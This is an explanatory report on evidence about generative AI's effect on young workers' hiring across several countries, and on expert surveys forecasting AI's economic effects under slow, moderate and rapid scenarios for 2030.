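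The size of the gap is less certain, because it is much smaller in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew 13 percentage points less than in the least exposed fifth in the ADP data. In the survey, the gap was only 2 points, which could be due to chance. The two sources show similar gaps, both above 20 points, in professional, information and financial services. They differ mainly in education, health and public administration. The ADP sample has too many large firms, so some young people may have found the same kind of work at employers outside it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also warn that the Census Bureau changed its population estimates in 2024, which makes the survey harder to compare from year to year.

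They found little difference in base pay growth between exposed and other jobs. By contrast, *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), an investment firm's study, compared 321 occupations by their use of Claude and reported slower wage growth in the most exposed ones after 2023, but no effect on employment. Because it compared whole occupations, it could easily have missed a fall in employment that affects only beginners. Its wage result is also odd, because the slowdown was worst for service workers and the lowest earners and undetectable among top earners. Service pay had risen unusually fast after the pandemic, and the end of that surge may explain the result better than AI does.

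### Results from other countries

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 AI-exposed occupations to government records of their jobs. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they found no significant effect of AI chatbots on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations, and ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent. This is strong evidence that chatbots had not harmed people who already had jobs. It is weaker evidence about people who were not hired, and the surveys ended in 2024, before AI agents became common.

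Norway had the highest workplace use of generative AI in Europe in 2025, at 35 percent of workers, compared with an EU average of 15 percent. Norwegian SciTech News' *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (2026) reports that researchers used three methods to compare young Norwegian workers in occupations with high and low exposure to AI, and found no evidence that AI had made the young especially vulnerable. If AI alone explained the American gap, Norway should probably have one too.

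French hiring looks more like American hiring. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI*, a Banque de France study of October 2026, that permanent hires of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist the work. In the press, Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29, and Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) put the fall in junior hiring in office occupations at 28 percent.

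The drop of 75,000 contracts does not mean that 75,000 jobs were lost, because terminations fell as well, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively was not clearly different from employment elsewhere. If an office of 20 people usually replaces four who leave each year, and one year only two leave, it hires only two. Hiring has halved, but the office is the same size, and AI need not have had anything to do with it. A fall in hiring is evidence of lost jobs only if the number of people employed also falls, as it did among young Americans in exposed occupations.

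Canadian data provide the best reason not to blame AI for all of young workers' job problems. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, a Statistics Canada study (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of how exposed jobs were to AI. According to Redim's *Studying computer science in Canada*, growth was weaker for younger workers but also for less educated ones, who tend to have less exposed jobs. The study's figures for coding are more like the American ones, as gains were concentrated among people aged 30 to 49 and there were none for those under 30.

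*The Weakest Link* (Royer and Tapp, 2026) shows that the job market for young Canadians has become much worse since early 2023. The weakness is concentrated among teenagers, whose unemployment rate was above 20 percent by mid-2026. Few teenagers work as analysts or programmers, so AI is a poor explanation for most of this weakness. The slowing economy is a better explanation, and Royer and Tapp's analysis confirms that it played a part.

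*Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026), from Örebro University in Sweden, attributes the overall fall in job advertisements mainly to a weaker economy. It also reports an effect from AI. In fields where AI matters, young people were finding it harder to get jobs while employment of older workers rose.

### Other explanations for weak youth hiring

ChatGPT's effect on hiring is hard to isolate because other conditions had also changed by the time it appeared. American interest rates had started to rise in March 2022, technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, and some office work had moved to people's homes, where beginners are harder to train. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), two economists at Google, argue that the AI explanation of the American figures is flawed and point to interest rates. Google sells AI, but their objection about timing doesn't depend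 on who employs them.

The Stanford economists tested these explanations on their payroll data. Without any adjustment, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew 18 percentage points less than in the least exposed fifth.

| Rival cause | What should happen if it explains the gap | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rates | The gap shrinks after adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to rates | Still 18 points |
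| Pandemic over-hiring | The exposed jobs stop losing ground once they return to their pre-pandemic position | They returned to it by late 2022, then lost about 17 points more |
| A slump in technology | The gap disappears without technology firms or computer occupations | Similar or slightly smaller |
| Remote work | The gap shrinks after adjusting for remote work | 15 points |
| Education | The gap shrinks after adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation | 9 points, or 6 in a second sample |

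The interest-rate test is weaker than it looks because its measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects manufacturing and construction, so it may miss how higher rates affect software companies or consultancies. The better argument against interest rates as the explanation is that the gap kept widening after rates had stopped rising and begun to fall.

Remote work is harder to dismiss as an explanation, because the jobs people can do from home are mostly jobs AI can help with. *The Broken Ladder*, a working paper by Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler, used 243 million records of new hires in four English-speaking countries. When it separated the two influences, remote work still mattered and the AI effect largely disappeared, according to HRD's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs*. The question remains unsettled, because when Brynjolfsson and colleagues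 followed the same method as closely as their data allowed, exposure to AI still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. The results may differ because Brynjolfsson's team defined junior workers by age, whereas Lambert and Schindler used the seniority of the role.

Offshoring should affect jobs that can be done remotely, since work done from home in Ohio can often be done from Manila. But the gap also appears in on-site jobs, such as bank teller and receptionist, so offshoring cannot be the whole explanation, though it could still account for some of the lost programming jobs.

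Adjusting for education reduces the gap most, but it is unclear how to interpret this. Language models are good at the textbook knowledge that colleges teach, so the adjustment may remove part of AI's effect. Or something else may have hurt graduates, such as poor schooling during the pandemic, and is being mistaken for an effect of AI. AI's true effect on young people in the sample could be anywhere from almost nothing to the full 18 points.

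How much a study can rule out depends on whom it compares:

- **Exposed and unexposed occupations.** This removes anything that affects all young workers alike, such as a general slowdown. It does not remove causes that mainly affect office work.
- **Different jobs in the same firm.** This also removes shocks to the firm, for example a bank that stops hiring because nobody wants a mortgage. The Stanford economists still found declines this way, but the estimates were less precise and changed when they improved their data processing. A firm that moves only its junior programming abroad would still look like a firm using AI.
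- **Firms that adopt AI and firms that don't.** This gets closer to actual use. AI World describes a study by Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini Maasoum of 62 million workers at 285,000 firms, which counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised for staff to integrate AI. Junior hiring at these firms slowed sharply from the first quarter of 2023, while senior employment kept growing. However, adopters may differ from other firms in many ways, and ChatGPT had been available for only a few months when the slowdown began.

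A better test would be an experiment that gave only a random half of a large group of employers access to AI agents, then compared hiring in the two halves over the next few years. This would show how AI affected hiring inside those firms, but it would miss jobs that disappeared because an AI-using firm took customers from a competitor. No such experiment on hiring exists. The Danish study comes closest, because it used differences in whether employers encouraged chatbot use.

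### Fewer hires instead of more layoffs

The gap in employment among young Americans opened because firms hired fewer of them for highly exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people in these occupations had become less likely to lose or leave their jobs since 2022, and that the drop was at least as large as for young people in the least exposed jobs. The Bank of Canada similarly found that people in highly exposed occupations had become more likely to be unemployed since 2019 because those without work took longer to find it, while people lost or left jobs at about the same rate whatever their exposure. This rise in unemployment began before ChatGPT, so AI cannot be its only cause.

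Employers have good reasons to reduce hiring before dismissing staff. Leaving a post empty requires no severance pay, doesn't upset existing staff, and is easy to reverse. A manager who isn't sure what AI will be able to do next year can delay hiring a trainee for six months, but she can't easily rehire an accountant who knows the clients. Beginners also do much of the work that AI is good at, because employers give them tasks that somebody else can check. The same pattern appears in France, where employment law makes dismissals expensive, and in the United States, where firing people is much easier, so the law is not the main reason.

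Spending on AI might also reduce hiring, even if AI does not yet do anybody's work. The economist Laura Ullrich told S&P Global (2025) that companies were investing massively in the hope of replacing workers soon, and that the investment itself "might be displacing hiring". If she is right, some of the lost hiring would return after disappointing results from the investment.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of California unemployment claims that found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among AI-exposed workers with college degrees.

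The unemployment rate is a poor measure of weak hiring of this kind, partly because the affected group is small. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and 57 percent of them were in the more exposed jobs in 2022. A 19 percent shortfall among young workers in those jobs equals about 1 percent of all jobs. If every missing worker were unemployed, the national rate would rise by about one percentage point. Most of them have probably found something else, so the real effect is much smaller.

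Slow population growth also hides weak hiring. American Action Forum's *The Mystery of the Missing Workers* explains that low birth rates, reduced immigration and deportations have almost stopped the American labour force from growing, so the economy needs hardly any new jobs to keep unemployment down. In the euro area, unemployment among 25- to 29-year-olds was 9.0 percent in early 2026, compared with 8.9 percent three years earlier (ECB, 2026). This is some evidence against a general collapse, but the unemployment rate doesn't capture graduates who settle for other work, such as someone who wanted to be an analyst and became a waiter.

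### Missing office jobs

A larger estimate comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit that prepares workers for AI. They calculate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if growth had continued at its 2005 to 2019 rate. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) gives the totals as about 31.9 million actual jobs and 33.4 million on the earlier trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. According to the researchers, most of the missing workers are people whom firms never hired.

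The estimate relies on a comparison with the past trend, which is the weakest design of all because anything that changed after 2019 can open a gap. The researchers themselves mention interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. The result also depends on the trend's slope. If white-collar employment would have grown 0.3 percentage points a year more slowly than before, perhaps because the labour force was growing more slowly, the gap of 1.5 million would shrink by nearly half. RAISE US's main partners include Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation, according to Kelly Education, though it is not obvious which way that would bias the estimate.

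Their figures on job advertisements are more informative because they include a comparison group. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of advertised jobs in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its average since 2021. That share hardly changed across the broader economy. RBC's *Frozen job ladder* finds that employment has moved furthest from its earlier trends in finance, insurance and information services. These industries use AI heavily, but the bank considers it too early to conclude that AI has caused a lasting break from those trends.

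An occupation's total employment can also hide differences by age. A chart SIEPR published using the ADP records shows that employment fell among the youngest American customer service representatives but stayed fairly stable or grew among older ones.

### Disruption for whom

None of this amounts to disruption for the economy as a whole. Employment in the ADP sample rose by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 percent even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. The French Treasury, DG Trésor, says researchers cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and too few firms use it much.

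Customer service and programming are the occupations most likely to show disruption. In the United States, employment in both has fallen among the youngest workers but held up among older ones. In Canada, employment of young programmers has stagnated. But an occupation that hires fewer beginners is not yet disappearing, and in programming it is hard to separate the effects of AI from those of the technology industry's other troubles.

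The change is largest for young Americans who want office jobs. The share of 22- to 25-year-olds in the ADP data who worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations fell from 57 percent in November 2022 to about 52 percent in June 2026. That is a fast shift, but most young workers in the sample are still in exposed occupations. AI probably caused part of the shift, because the losses are concentrated in work where people hand whole tasks to AI and because they continued after the other likely causes had faded. The Norwegian result and the effect of adjusting for education are good reasons not to attribute the whole shift to AI.

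Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz found that Canadians who left college in a typical recession earned about 9 percent less at first, and that the loss took around ten years to fade. A similar loss for this generation would be serious but temporary. The change would be hard to reverse, and so count as disruption, if firms permanently stopped training beginners. The figures so far cover less than four years, which is too short a period to show whether that has happened.

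## What forecasters expect if AI advances rapidly

The employment figures since 2022 reflect AI far weaker than some companies hope to build by 2030. Nobody can yet observe how stronger AI would affect the economy, but researchers can ask people to predict it. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked how far AI would advance by 2030 and what would happen to the US economy at each level of progress. Answers to the second question show how much economic change people think AI progress is enough to cause.

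Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (staff of AI companies and policy researchers), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours on average. They paid experts $100 an hour, but only about 3 percent of the 4,866 experts they contacted finished the survey. They also invited Nobel laureates and other prominent economists, but only two of them are in the final sample.

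### Three scenarios for 2030

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Reviews the literature like a capable PhD student | Automated labs quickly improve existing technology, such as solar cells | Finishes years of research in days, weeks or months |
| Freelance programming | About half of jobs that take a person 8 hours | Almost all jobs that take up to 5 days | No human freelancer does better |
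| Office work | Resolves most customer complaints | Can replace nearly all of a customer service team | Outperforms paralegals and bookkeepers, and can run a company |
| Robots and cars | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly | Load one in any US home as fast as most people, and taxis drive anywhere a person can | Do housework and fix plumbing in any home in the world, and taxis are 99.9 percent safer than human drivers |

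The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anybody uses it. An ability counts only if AI costs no more than a professional and is about as reliable.

On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent chance, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. AI experts gave the rapid scenario only a slightly higher chance, 16 percent.

### What they expect to happen

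Without assuming any scenario, the median economist expected the US economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year, both in the late 2020s and in the late 2040s. For the late 2020s, eight of nine government and private forecasts were between 1.9 and 2.1 percent, so the economists were slightly optimistic. Their figure is close to the average of their forecasts for the three scenarios, weighted by probability:

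(0.39 × 2.0) + (0.47 × 2.6) + (0.14 × 3.3) = 2.5 percent

An economist with these views who became certain of rapid progress would raise her growth forecast by only 0.8 points. The other medians show larger changes:

| Economists' median forecast | Recent level | 2050, no scenario assumed | 2030, rapid | 2050, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, average of five years | 2.4 percent | 2.5 percent | 3.3 percent | 3.5 percent |
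| Labour-force participation | 62.6 percent | 58.3 percent | 59 percent | 55 percent |
| Unemployment | About 4 percent | 5 percent | 6 percent | 6 percent |
| Labour share | 55.5 percent | 50 percent | 52 percent | 45 percent |
| Wealth owned by the richest tenth | 71 percent | 75 percent | 75 percent | 80 percent |
| Working hours in which people use generative AI | 3.4 percent | 40 percent | 24 percent | 62 percent |

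Labour-force participation is the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one. In the rapid scenario it falls much more than unemployment rises, so the economists expect many people to stop looking for work. They forecast that participation in 2050 will be 4.2 percentage points lower in the rapid scenario than in the slow one, which Karger and colleagues estimate is equivalent to about 10 million lost jobs. Most of the rest of the decline would happen anyway, partly because the population is ageing.

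In the rapid scenario, the economists expect the economy to grow by about 4 percent a year, as it did from 1951 to 1973. They also expect workers' share of income to fall by ten percentage points and one adult in thirteen to leave the labour force. These changes in how people work and earn would be large and probably hard to reverse, so the forecast amounts to disruption without explosive growth.

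In the rapid scenario, the median forecast for growth in the late 2040s is 3.5 percent among economists and 5.3 percent among AI experts. The combined median is 4.0 percent. The study's abstract uses the combined figure, while its main text often uses the economists' figure. The two groups nearly agree on participation, at 55 and 54 percent.

The economists' figures also depend on weighting. Respondents were younger and more often European than the economists invited, so Karger and colleagues gave extra weight to experienced and North American respondents. Without this weighting, the economists' medians for the rapid scenario in 2050 were 4.0 percent growth and 58 percent participation. A half-point difference between groups therefore deserves little attention.

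The uncertainty within each group matters more than the differences between groups. In the rapid scenario, the economists' typical 80 percent range was 1 to 7 percent for economic growth in the late 2040s and 45.5 to 61 percent for labor force participation. A quarter of the AI experts gave a central forecast of at least 10 percent growth, but no group's median growth forecast was close to 30 percent.

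The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, lists the reasons economists gave for expecting so little growth from such capable AI. They mentioned slow and uneven adoption, the time it takes to build power stations and data centres, an ageing population and trade wars. Some pointed out that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth.

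The forecasters' estimates for hours of use fit the adoption argument. They expected people to use generative AI in about 10 percent of working hours by 2030, close to the slower of the two adoption paths calculated earlier. Even if AI outperforms the best programmers and clerks, they expected only 24 percent. That measure counts hours in which a person uses AI, so it could miss an AI agent that does a whole job alone.

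### How near the rapid scenario is

AI has not clearly met any of the rapid scenario's main milestones, though the deadline is still four years away.

Programming has moved furthest towards the scenario. In August 2025, the best model succeeded half the time at software tasks that take people 2 hours and 17 minutes. If that task length has kept doubling every 131 days, it is now about 30 hours. AI has therefore probably passed the slow scenario's standard, but the moderate scenario requires success at almost all five-day jobs, not just half. Outside programming, the best model still fails on most projects in the Remote Labor Index and falls short of Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

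AI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture in mathematics resembles the research in the rapid scenario. But AI has not by itself produced either of the scenario's examples, which are materials that transform energy storage and cures designed for one patient's cancer. Robots are the furthest from what the scenario describes. Driverless taxis still serve only certain areas, and no robot on sale can walk into an unfamiliar house, wash the dishes and repair the sink.

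The survey asks which scenario a panel of experts would choose in 2030 as the best overall match to reality. A world where AI is superhuman at mathematics but robots are clumsy might therefore count as moderate, even if the mathematical ability mattered more to the economy.

Economists' expectations of rapid AI progress may already have risen. In February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute put a shorter version of the questions to a different panel. The median economist there gave the rapid scenario a 20 percent chance, compared with 10 percent in the main survey, though some of the difference may come from who was on the panel. Growth forecasts for 2030 hardly differed, with a median of 2.5 percent overall in both panels. If AI advanced rapidly, the newer panel expected slightly less growth than the main one, 3.0 percent instead of 3.3.

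### Whether experts disagree about AI or about the economy

Karger and colleagues wanted to know why the economists' forecasts differed. They combined everybody's forecasts into one distribution and divided its variance, a measure of spread, into four parts. For growth up to 2030, the result was:

| Source of the spread | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 79 percent |
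| Differences between economists about growth within a scenario | 16 percent |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 5 percent |
| Differences between economists about how likely rapid progress is | 0.3 percent |

Most of the spread is uncertainty, not disagreement. Where the economists do disagree, it is overwhelmingly about what AI would do to the economy.

Economists' disagreement about how likely the rapid scenario is has little effect on their growth forecasts. The lower and upper quartiles for its probability are 7 and 20 percent. The published figures imply that the group expects growth to be about one percentage point higher in the rapid scenario than in the others, so moving from the lower quartile to the upper raises a forecast by only about 0.13 points. Economists differ more about growth within the rapid scenario, where the quartiles are 2.9 and 4.5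 percent, a difference of 1.6 points.

The same reasoning exposes a limit of the method. The last row of the table comes from this formula:

spread from disagreement about AI progress = (growth gap between scenarios)² × variance of the probabilities

If the group expected rapid progress to add ten points to growth instead of one, the variance in the last row would be a hundred times as large, even if nobody changed their view of how fast AI is advancing. It would then exceed the current disagreement about growth within scenarios. The result therefore holds for people who think even very capable AI would change growth only a little, and it doesn't show that the speed of AI progress is unimportant.

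Karger and colleagues admit that two people could imagine different levels of AI under the same scenario, which would make a disagreement about AI look like one about economics. Their calculation also combines the slow and moderate scenarios, though separating them would probably move only about 1 percent of the variance. The results for 2050 have a bigger problem, because the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. One economist expected AI to be equally capable by 2050 whichever scenario held in 2030. Disagreement about growth in 2050 may therefore partly reflect disagreement about AI progress in the 20 years after 2030.

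### A different reading of published forecasts

The economist Tom Cunningham had reached the opposite conclusion before the survey finished: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." His *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) compiles 14 published estimates of how much AI would add to annual growth, ranging from Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points to about 30 in the GATE model.

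The assumptions behind the estimates largely support him. The IMF's estimate for Europe, 0.2 points a year, uses the same three main inputs as Acemoglu's. The Penn Wharton Budget Model lets the saving on labour costs rise from 25 to 40 percent over several decades, but keeps Acemoglu's low figure for the share of tasks worth automating among those AI could affect. Its estimate is 0.15 points. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh instead assume AI will be able to do all work within 20 years. In their model, growth rises to about 18 percent a year and wages fall by about 85 percent. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* compares Acemoglu with Korinek and also begins with which jobs AI can do.

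The estimates reflect the models' assumptions, which may differ from what their authors believe. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, said he did not personally expect US growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years. The estimates also measure different things. Some are for total factor productivity (TFP) and others for GDP, and several are for Europe.

A rough comparison suggests that Cunningham is not entirely right, because forecasts that assume similar AI can still differ widely. In the rapid scenario, where AI and robots surpass people at most cognitive and physical work, the surveyed economists expect annual growth of 3.3 percent by 2030. With roughly similar AI, growth in GATE passes 30 percent a year, about nine times as much. Most of that gap must come from assumptions about adoption, investment and the work left for people.

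The two findings are therefore partly compatible. As Cunningham argues, Acemoglu and Korinek disagree so much mainly because they make different assumptions about AI. But even if the economists in the survey shared the AI assumptions of people who expect explosive growth, they would still expect much less growth.

One possible explanation is that the economists did not take the scenario literally, or thought it left people with important work, since humans in it still set the high-level vision. In *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham (2026) admits that he worked on the economics of AI for two years without really asking what would happen if computers could do everything people can. He now thinks that "things would go bananas". A better test would be to ask the same economists about AI that can do every job more cheaply than any person.

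### The 2022 tournament

The superforecasters and AI experts in the 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks disagreed far more about extreme growth. The superforecasters first estimated a 5 percent chance, and later a 2.5 percent chance, that world output would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2100. The AI experts estimated a 25 percent chance.

These small probabilities are imprecise. The superforecasters gave a 3.75 percent chance of the same growth by 2070 but only 2.5 percent by 2100. Different people may have answered the two questions, but a consistent forecaster could not give the later date a lower probability. The tenfold gap between the groups is too large for this imprecision to explain.

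The Forecasting Research Institute later tested whether longer discussion would bring forecasters closer to agreement. In 2023 it brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for an eight-week *adversarial collaboration* about the probability of catastrophe by 2100, not growth. The worried group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 percent. If careful people can study each other's arguments for weeks and still differ more than a hundredfold, the average of their answers is weak evidence of the true risk.

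### The public and the economists' open letter

The public's forecasts in the 2026 survey were similar to the experts'. The median member of the public expected 2.4 percent growth by 2030, and 4.5 percent by 2050 in the rapid scenario. The public and the economists differed much more over what the government should do. Among the public, 57 percent supported a federal job guarantee, compared with 14 percent of economists, and 48 percent supported a universal basic income of $1,000 a month, compared with 37 percent of economists. Economists preferred retraining for displaced workers, which 72 percent supported, though some doubted that any labour-market policy could keep up with rapid progress.

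In July 2026, a group of economists sounded far more alarmed than the survey's respondents. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced an open letter organised by Brynjolfsson, Korinek, Cunningham and Ajay Agrawal. The four-sentence letter warns that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time, and calls for institutions that steer AI towards helping people. According to the Associated Press (2026), the first signatories were more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates. The MIT Stone Center's *We Must Act Now* (2026) reports that its co-directors, including Acemoglu, also signed.

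Acemoglu could sign the letter without abandoning his low growth estimate, because the letter says only that AI *could* cause such a transformation and gives no probability or date. Somebody who thought the chance was 2 percent might still want governments to prepare. Fortune (2026) reports that Michael Spence, another Nobel laureate, called for an "all hands on deck" effort while stressing how uncertain the size and timing of the transformation are.

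Still, the letter emphasises an outcome that the surveyed economists considered very unlikely. They gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance and typically put about a 10 percent chance on growth above 7 percent if that scenario occurred. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 1 in 70 chance of such growth by the late 2040s through rapid progress before 2030. The letter is good evidence that many leading economists take radical change seriously, but it does not show that they expect it.

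### What the forecasts are worth

Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions about world events that were settled within about a year, so they could learn from their mistakes. Nobody has a comparable record of forecasting the effects of a new kind of worker over 25 years.

Forecasters have a poor record of predicting AI progress. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6 percent. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. This is a good reason to doubt the 14 percent forecast for rapid progress, but a weaker reason to doubt the growth forecasts within that scenario, because people can underestimate a technology and still be right that economies absorb it slowly.

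The survey's format may also have kept the answers close to the past. Respondents saw a chart of past values while forecasting, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that this may have influenced them too much. The question about scenarios also told respondents what an earlier panel had predicted. History is a sensible starting point for most economic forecasts, but it contains no example of machines that could do most human work. A forecaster who relies on it largely assumes that AI will resemble earlier technologies, which is the point in dispute.

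Conditional forecasts are also hard to check. If the panel decides in 2030 that progress was slow or moderate, which the economists consider 86 percent likely, nobody will learn whether 3.3 percent was the right forecast for the rapid scenario.

Forecasts that don't assume a particular scenario are easier to check, and one looks doubtful. The economists expected the labour share to fall to 54.3 percent by 2030, but the latest official figure is already lower, at 52.7 percent. Karger and colleagues calculated their starting level from an index, so the two figures may not be fully comparable.
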